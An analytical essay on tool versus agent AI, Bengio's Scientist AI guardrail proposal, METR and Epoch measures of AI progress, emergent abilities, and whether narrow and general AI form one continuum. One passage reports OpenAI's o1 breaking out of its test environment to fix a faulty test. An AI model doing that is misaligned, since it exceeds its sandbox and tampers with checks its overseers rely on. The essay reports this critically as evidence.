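The writer Gwern Branwen makes the economic case for agent AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A person who approves every action limits how fast the process can go. If the AI and the person each take five minutes over a decision, making the AI a hundred times faster cuts the total only from 10 minutes to 5.05. Competitors who remove the person can go much faster. Gwern describes the same pattern in "advanced chess", where people played with computer assistance. At first the people chose most of the moves, but as the programs improved, human involvement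 increasingly caused mistakes.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its actions can learn more efficiently. It can pick the most informative data, run its own experiments and use more computing power on hard questions. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by taking no action except to answer.

This second argument relies on a very broad meaning of "action". Gwern counts choices inside a program as actions, such as which part of an input to concentrate on. A system can make these choices without affecting anything outside the computer, so they don't show that a tool in Karnofsky's sense must be less intelligent. Running experiments is a better example, because it often requires acting on the world.

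### Services instead of agents

K. Eric Drexler thought that both sides gave agents too central a place. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, in which advanced AI is a growing collection of systems that each perform some task and together could cover everything people want done. A company might use separate services to translate documents, design parts and check its accounts. Agents would be one "class of service-providing products" (quoted on EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*), and progress would not depend on them.

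LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. An agent with general intelligence would pursue open-ended goals indefinitely. Most uses of AI agents in 2026 look more like services by this definition, since a coding agent stops when it has fixed the bug. But one general model often does work that, in Drexler's account, would be spread over many systems. A series of bounded jobs can also add up to an open-ended one if each job ends by starting the next.

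### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues accept much of the case that agents are dangerous, and propose a system that explains the world without trying to change it. They argue that an AI needs three things to pose a risk of escaping human control: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals.

It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. In symbols, the probability of answer *Y* to question *X*, given data *D*, is

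$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

where *T* is a theory and *P*(*T* | *D*) is the weight it deserves in light of the data. Simpler theories start with more weight. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and have equal weight, and an agent wants to take an action that one theory gives a 30% chance of serious harm and the other gives none. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 15%. A system that had settled on the reassuring theory would have reported no risk.

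This design addresses part of Yudkowsky's objection. Karnofsky's tool searches for the best action, but a Scientist AI only estimates probabilities. In principle each question has one correct estimate, so the AI has no room to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Predictions can still influence events, as when a forecast changes how people vote. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about an imaginary world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect.

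Bengio and colleagues hope that scientists could use the system for research, and that it could also serve as a guardrail, blocking an agent's actions when the estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent. This would be hard to achieve because training methods for agents already work at a large scale, whereas researchers had tried the proposed methods only on small, specialized theories when Bengio and colleagues were writing. A real system would also only approximate the correct probabilities. The starting weights would depend on the language in which the theories are written, and Legg and Hutter's formula has a version of the same problem.

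Bengio and colleagues also admit that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software carry out the answer, and feed back the results. This is the same loop that turns a language model into an agent, so the design needs protection against misuse as well as accidents.

### What the spread of agents settles

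Since 2024, companies have put this loop into ordinary products. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention Anthropic's release of a model that could operate a computer, Microsoft's tools for building agents, and Salesforce's aim of deploying a billion agents by the end of 2025. Developers built agents because users wanted them, as Gwern predicted, and Karnofsky was wrong to expect that advanced AI would normally run as a tool.

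GPT-3 became very general by learning to predict a fixed collection of text, and developers added tools to language models only later. This sequence of events is evidence against the claim that broad ability requires agency from the start. The popularity of agents is not evidence about their safety, so it does not undermine Karnofsky's claim that tools would be safer.

It is less clear whether agency makes systems more intelligent or only more useful. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics by learning from its own attempts, which fits Gwern's argument, but solving those problems did not require it to act on the outside world. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, goes further, arguing that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. The incident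 is good evidence that a model can take unexpected steps to complete a task, but weak evidence that it has goals that outlast the task.

The spread of agents does not show that developers have made them safe, either. Karnofsky had appealed to the conventional view that nobody should let a computer act in the world until they are very sure it will help. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which selects systems using Chan and colleagues' four features, found that only 19.4% of those listed had a publicly disclosed formal safety policy and fewer than 10% had reported external safety evaluations. Some developers may have run tests they did not publish, but users had no way to know.

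## Measuring ability with a single number

Agents that work in a loop can attempt much longer jobs than a chatbot, so it is natural to compare them by the length of task they can finish. METR, the evaluation group that put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, used this idea to build the best-known measure of AI progress. Epoch AI instead combines the results of many tests into an index. Both numbers rank models plausibly, but it is much less clear whether they measure how much better one model is than another. Most claims about the speed of progress depend on the size of those differences.

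### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. It is not the time the AI takes, which is usually several times shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took people a few seconds. People took 56 minutes to write a program that converts data between two formats, and eight hours to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

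The method has four steps.

1. Time people: Skilled professionals do each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours would give a length of two hours. Where METR had no usable attempt, researchers estimated the length.
2. Run the model: The model tries each task about eight times in a harness, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
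3. Fit a curve: A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, gives the chance of success for each task length, measured on a logarithmic scale.
4. Read off the horizon: The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope. The choice of base for the logarithms of *h* and *t* changes only the value of *β*. With base 2, the slope shows what happens each time the task length doubles.

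Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.41. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.41 gives 3.4, so the task has to be 3.4 doublings shorter than 12 hours, or about a tenth as long. The 80% horizon is therefore about 70 minutes.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 40% |
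| 12 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 3 hours | 69% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |

These numbers are close to real ones. Alexander Barry's analysis for METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and his figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

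METR counts only work that people cannot easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task. By this rule, the payroll program of the 1950s would have a time horizon equal to the few minutes a clerk needed to calculate one employee's wages, even if it processed a whole factory's payroll overnight.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Growth then sped up. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated that the horizon grew about sixfold over the next nine months, which works out to a doubling about every three and a half months.

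### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks, or standard tests, are useful for only a few years. Early models score close to zero on a hard one, and later models all score close to 100%. Epoch AI addresses this by linking 41 benchmarks into one index. If two models have no tests in common, the index can still compare them through other models that share tests with both.

The formula in Epoch AI's current method is

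$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that fit the known scores.

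Two benchmarks can be equally difficult but differ in how sharply they separate models. ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value follows from those two. The index includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%, so it could not include a system as narrow as Deep Blue.

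METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. Both adapt item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who took different exams. But METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. A horizon is therefore easier to interpret than an index value, which Epoch AI calls an abstract number.

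### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where the runner in second place may have lost by a second or by a minute. On an interval scale, equal gaps represent equal amounts. In degrees Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense. Length, time and temperature in kelvins are measured on ratio scales. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is an increase of only 3.5% in kelvins.

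An ordinal scale ranks models but does not measure how far apart they are. If three models score 1, 2 and 3, and only the order means anything, then scores of 1, 2 and 100 would describe them just as well. The third model would still rank highest, but the gap between the second and third would be far larger than the gap between the first and second. Claiming that progress is speeding up requires at least an interval scale, because it compares the sizes of these gaps, and claiming that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

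### Lewis's argument

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of general AI ability is a true interval scale. He thinks the measures can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites him among METR's critics.

He points out that a test score is evidence of ability only if two connections hold. The score has to reflect what the test measures, such as success at answering maths questions, and that has to reflect what people care about, such as being good at maths. Loose connections are enough for a ranking. A student who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better. That would require both connections to be almost exact, as they are in sprinting, where someone who runs 100 metres in half the time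 is twice as fast.

Lewis gives an example using METR's horizons for two consecutive versions of one model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If ability rose in proportion to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would have gained 426 minutes' worth of ability over Opus 4.5, more than the 293 minutes' worth produced by all work on AI from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd for a minor update. He admits that the example is extreme, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its estimate was very uncertain, but he finds similar oddities elsewhere on the curve.

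The comparison looks very different when measured in doublings. Opus 4.6's horizon was 1.3 doublings longer than Opus 4.5's, which was about 13 doublings longer than GPT-2's, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of the progress since 2019. METR's data fit both descriptions. Choosing between them depends on how ability relates to task length, which the data do not show.

Lewis suspects that doublings of the horizon measure ability better than hours do. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a model that improved by equal steps would show exponential growth in its horizon. He also found that each doubling corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points on METR's tasks. Charted over time, scores therefore rise fairly steadily, while the horizon in hours rises more and more steeply.

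The Epoch index has a different weakness. The gaps between its scores come from the assumed curve, on which going from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from another simple assumption, that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%. Lewis thinks the exact curve matters little for the overall picture. He worries more about which tests the index includes, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time.

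Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test multi-step reasoning, where the newest models are strongest, and have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. This might explain why the index appears to accelerate in 2024. METR's tasks could have a similar problem, because they combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that may separate models more sharply. If so, the two measures do not independently confirm the acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would produce much the same pattern.

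### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, tested this assumption in October 2026 using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which systems had solved it, and fitted a flexible curve to convert the time humans take on a task into difficulty.

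The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a typical two-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did by all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest systems the two methods gave nearly the same results.

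Lewis could object that their difficulty scale also assumes a logistic curve, which would weaken any precise statement about how much harder the second increase is. The objection matters less for the flat stretch, because two tasks that AI systems solve equally often are equally difficult on any scale that preserves the order.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their method also gives each system an ability score, which draws on the human times but is not a length of time. These scores rise almost exactly in line with the logarithm of METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore show well how the odds of success on this set of tasks have improved, even where the labels in minutes and hours are misleading. The pattern may not continue for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

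### METR's defence

METR's researchers concede much of this. Kwa wrote in his January 2026 note that people overstate the precision of METR's time horizons. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Kwa also denied that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work AI can automate.

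He defended the rate of growth instead. Horizons have risen from seconds to hours, so an error large enough to ruin a comparison between two models barely changes a trend over several years. Many errors also affect all models alike. For example, an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every horizon. Even if METR's horizons were all ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon less than two years later than the trend predicts, assuming a seven-month doubling time.

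A reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports him. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could still raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord argues more generally that the clear trend line is a sign that METR is measuring something real.

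The people METR timed are a more serious concern. Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, calls them a very small and biased sample and describes the tasks as contrived. Kwa and colleagues themselves found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If the contractors were slower by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be right. The doubling time would be wrong if the factor varied with task length. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

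Barry's analysis for METR shows that even the ranking of two models can be wrong when they are close. He changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the curve had to slope gently to fit those failures. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% sooner. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

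METR has since tried to extend the range. Its page on horizons warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This should improve precision and realism, but it does not answer Lewis's objection, because even a perfectly measured horizon would not show how much ability a doubling represents.

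### Claims that need only a ranking

Some common claims about progress hold up even if Lewis is completely right.

| Claim | What it requires | Sound if only rankings are? |
|---|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A at these tasks | An order | Yes, unless they are close |
| Model B reached model A's level nine months later | An order and a calendar | Yes |
| A model has passed a fixed level | An order | Yes |
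| Ability improved faster after 2024 | Equal intervals | No |
| This release was the biggest advance so far | Equal intervals | No |
| Model B is twice as capable as model A | Equal intervals and a true zero | No |

Companies and governments can therefore still ask whether a model has passed a given level, or how many months one developer is behind another. But they cannot measure the speed of progress by counting how often a new model takes first place. Lewis points out that a company could release one large improvement as a hundred small ones, and new models would then take first place far more often without any faster progress.

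Claims about task length are easier to justify than claims about ability because time is a ratio scale. If the human times are accurate, it makes sense to say that the tasks a model completes half the time have become twice as long. Kwa expects the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, by about 2030 if it keeps doubling every seven months. This forecast does not assume that each doubling adds the same amount of ability.

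## Whether all these systems lie on one continuum

METR and Epoch AI mostly compare language models with other language models. The scale from automation to AGI covers much more, placing a payroll program, a chess computer and a hypothetical general agent on a single line. The argument for placing them on one line has three premises.

1. All these systems are computers running programs.
2. Their abilities have grown in increments, as developers added data, computing power and better methods.
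3. Further increments of the same kind will lead to a general agent.

If all three hold, current systems are already part of the way to AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, attribute this view to two influential writers. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow" as engineers refined and combined their methods. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that starts far below human level, reaches it, matches all of humanity combined, and then keeps improving.

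### What shared computation shows

The first premise is true. As Turing argued, any universal computer with enough storage and speed could run both the payroll program and the agent of 2026. But video games and weather models run on the same computers, and people don't generally count them as early stages of AGI.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a machine containing a table with a good reply to anything a person might type. It could pass any typed test, but Maudlin thinks nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table would not fit in the visible universe. Maudlin replies that this doesn't matter, because he only wants to show that an unintelligent system could produce the same behaviour as an intelligent one. If he is right about the table, two programs can differ in kind even when they give identical answers.

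### Sudden jumps in ability

The second premise clearly holds for inputs, since developers made models larger and trained them on more text, but it is less clear that abilities grew as gradually. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. One case was three-digit addition, for which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

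A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Exact marking gives no credit for a sum unless every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting all *L* digits right is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

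The table shows what happens to a five-digit answer as *p* rises in equal steps.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at every step, but the chance of a perfect answer barely changes at first and then rises steeply. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero.

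Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 and related models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact marking but added many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of marking. The formula is only approximate, because the digits of a sum are not independent.

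Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests. But those tests were also scored all-or-nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored LaMDA, a Google language model, by the probability it gave the right option, its jumps disappeared.

Partial credit is better for predicting what a larger model will do, but exact marking is more relevant to a bank, which cannot use a total with one wrong digit.

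Some jumps remain under better measurement, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, on two multiple-choice exams, even the probability a model assigned to the correct answer began to improve only once training had reduced its errors in predicting text below a certain level.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports sudden changes within single training runs. The researchers studied small language models of five sizes, each trained ten times with different random seeds. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right continuation stayed tiny for much of the training and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, the model learned which earlier parts of the text to draw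 on. When the researchers transplanted that pattern of attention into the previous copy, that copy gained most of the ability too. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and more reliably.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between, even on a continuous measure. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, so researchers who train one model of each size, as is usual, may see a sudden jump when only the odds of success have improved. There was also a real threshold, in that no run succeeded below a certain size, but most runs still failed until the models were much larger.

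The second premise is therefore roughly right about averages but wrong about some individual skills. Neither result settles whether general systems differ in kind from narrow ones. Krakauer and colleagues point out that emergence in physics need not be abrupt. Physicists can describe water by its pressure and flow without tracking each molecule, and this counts as emergence because the simpler description works, however gradually the behaviour appeared.

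### The monkey and the moon

The third premise is the weakest. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the reasoning behind it the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit this fallacy when they see a program do something impressive and assume it is the first step on a path that leads to AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon".

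Mitchell revived the objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first fallacy she lists is that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". Her examples include descriptions of Deep Blue and GPT-3 as steps towards something much larger. Like Dreyfus, she thought the unexpected obstacle was common sense.

The monkey comparison doesn't quite support Mitchell's wording. A monkey in a tree is higher than one on the ground, and height is a continuum that extends to the moon. Climbing is the wrong method for getting there, because no improvement in it will take the monkey above the top of the tree. So the comparison counts against the third premise, but narrow and general systems could still lie on one scale.

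Deep Blue fits the comparison well, because faster chips and more chess knowledge would have improved only its chess. GPT-3 fits it badly, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, consider this kind of learning especially important because it extends a model's range beyond the tasks in its training data to any task a user can describe. Developers also kept building on it, and the agents of late 2026 still rely on language models that take their task from a prompt. Chess computers did not become the basis for these agents. GPT-3 was therefore a step towards more general systems, even if this path stops short of AGI.

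Critics have also mistaken a temporary limit for a permanent one. On Word in Context, a test of understanding what words mean, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suggested that its design might be the cause and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues note that Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 and about three times as many parameters, later beat chance.

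One success of this kind cannot show that scale will overcome every obstacle. The premise also depends on what counts as an increment "of the same kind". If only data and computing power count, the premise is already doubtful, because the agents of 2026 also needed a harness and reinforcement learning on checked answers. If any new method counts, the premise means little more than that research will eventually succeed, and by that standard the climb of Dreyfus's monkey was also progress toward rockets.

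### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines often master what people find hard before what people find easy, the reverse of what one might expect on a scale with human ability near the top. It was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests like an adult, but difficult or impossible to make them see and move like a one-year-old. Moravec's explanation, which Mitchell quotes, is that perception and movement evolved over a billion years, so people do these things well without noticing how complex they are, while deliberate reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought".

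A machine that does well at a task people find hard may therefore be unable to do things that any child can. But the paradox is no reason to think that machines won't master the skills people admire. If chess was easier for computers than it looked, other difficult intellectual work might be too. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that AI systems have since earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

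The tasks that are hard for machines also change. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among them, and within two years chatbots could do it fluently. The paradox is a good reason not to rank machines by how hard people find a task, but it doesn't show that there is any skill machines can never acquire.

### Language as the decisive step

Some people accept that AI has progressed gradually but think one step mattered more than the rest. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. To predict the next word of any text, a model needs knowledge of its subject. A person who loses the ability to speak after a brain injury may still play chess or do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas finds no clean separation between language and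 reasoning in language models.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the AI models of 2023 to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but unlike earlier machines it could follow loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose. Later computers were far better but no more general in that sense. They argue by analogy that the models of 2023 were already general, and that later models would improve on them.

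Agüera y Arcas and Norvig see "a meaningful discontinuity between narrow and general intelligence", but they also write that "general intelligence is continuous", citing Schaeffer and colleagues. The two statements are compatible if the first is about which tasks a system accepts and the second is about how many it does well. Deep Blue accepted only chess positions, whereas any language model accepts any task that a user can put into words, which is a sharp difference. Language models differ from each other by degree in how many of those tasks they do well. GPT-2 accepted the same requests as GPT-3 but mostly could not pick up a new task from a few examples.

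This makes the comparison with ENIAC less convincing. ENIAC could in principle run almost any program, given enough time and memory. A weak language model accepts any request but can fulfill only some of them, and giving it longer to answer does not make it good at law.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence", as The Yale Review reports. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued the opposite a year later, reasoning that a network learns about the world in order to predict words accurately. The success of language models since then supports Sutskever's view of how much a system can learn from text. It does not fully test LeCun and Browning's claim, because many later models also trained on images and sound, and on tasks where a program checked the answers.

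### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers, reject the idea that all these systems lie on one continuum. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman strengths with mistakes few people would make. They build on Susan Schneider's argument that an AI system could far exceed people in some areas without ever having a human-like mix of abilities. Human-like AI may therefore never appear as a warning that superintelligence is coming.

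Part of their case is that the human level is a poor marker on the continuum. It shifts over time, as when people stopped treating chess as the height of intelligence once machines had mastered it. It is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. And it may be unprincipled, since other apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling.

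Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in environments. Their deeper objection, which would apply to any marker, is that there is no neutral way to weight the huge number of possible environments. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different result. People themselves succeed in only a small range of environments. Few human plans would work in the deep sea, and a test set entirely on land would be unfair to a dolphin.

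They conclude that one bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system has broad ability. Both conclusions are sensible, though many mistakes across many tasks would be evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

The argument is strongest against comparisons between very different systems. Among language models, abilities tend to improve together, so an index like Epoch AI's can be a useful summary even if no single number could be used to compare a language model with Deep Blue. Some comparisons between different systems also hold however their abilities are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

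### Ranking the five reference systems

Ranking the five reference systems separately on several properties shows which comparisons hold for every property. The ranks below are rough judgements. A higher number means more of a property, and equal numbers are ties. "Learning" means how much of a system's skill came from training rather than from rules people wrote. The agent ranked here is one whose user approves every command.

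| System | Autonomy | Learning | Generality | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep Blue | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlphaZero | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool-using agent of late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first three systems worked without anyone approving each step, while a person decided what to do with each of GPT-3's answers. AlphaZero ranks lowest on generality because each trained copy played only one game. Deep Blue and AlphaZero rank above GPT-3 on agency because they chose moves for their effect on the game, whereas GPT-3 only continued text.

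The ranks are only ordinal, so adding them up would be a mistake. Deep Blue and GPT-3 both total 7, but if the levels of agency were numbered 1, 2, 10 and 20 instead, Deep Blue would total 14.

A safer rule puts one system above another only if it is at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. In symbols, system *x* ranks at or above system *y* when

$$x_i \ge y_i \quad \text{for every property } i$$

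This gives a partial order, a consistent ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, but if two systems each beat the other on something, neither ranks above the other.

The rule ranks only four of the ten pairs among the five systems. AlphaZero is above Deep Blue, both are above the payroll program, and the agent is above GPT-3. This gives two separate rankings instead of one. Even the payroll program and the agent are unranked relative to each other, because the payroll program has more autonomy.

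If the user lets the agent run without approval, its autonomy rises to 2 and it moves above all the others. This change of settings doesn't make the agent any more capable, so it makes sense to leave autonomy out of a scale of ability. The rule then ranks eight of the ten pairs, and the agent is at the top whatever its settings. The rule doesn't rank GPT-3 against Deep Blue or AlphaZero, because GPT-3 is more general but they have more agency. Putting all five systems on a single line requires deciding whether generality or agency matters more.

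### No sharp line and no difference in kind

The lack of a sharp line between these systems does not show that they are the same in kind, though people often infer that it does. An unbroken chain of parents and offspring connects people with ancient fish, and no parent in it belonged to a different species from its young, yet people and fish are different kinds of animal. A sharp line can also exist without a difference in kind, as with a voting age of 18.

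The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors relied on this distinction in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, which Daily Nous describes. They wrote that for general intelligence "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but that there are clear cases on both sides: people have it and a pocket calculator does not. They judged that current AI systems have it too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that there is no sharp break between narrow and general, but would rather abandon the series of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Both positions are compatible with the lack of a sharp break, since Chen and colleagues need only clear cases, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the series for a separate reason, that it puts everything in a single order.

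A difference in kind could instead lie in how a system works. If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* gives the example of Alice and Beth, who move to a new town. Alice memorizes the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited. Memorizing more routes would broaden Alice's knowledge without giving her Beth's ability to work out a new one.

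By this standard, the payroll program and the agent of 2026 differ in kind, even though GPT-2 and GPT-3 fall between them. The program applies fixed rules to one task, while the agent can work out how to do tasks that its developers never considered.

It is harder to say whether the agent also differs in kind from a person. Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models had at best emergent capabilities, like a vast collection of calculators, and that nobody had shown them to have emergent intelligence. A person with real understanding reuses a few ideas by analogy, as physicists use the inverse square law for both gravity and electricity. Test scores alone cannot show whether a model does this, because a large enough collection of separate skills might earn the same scores.

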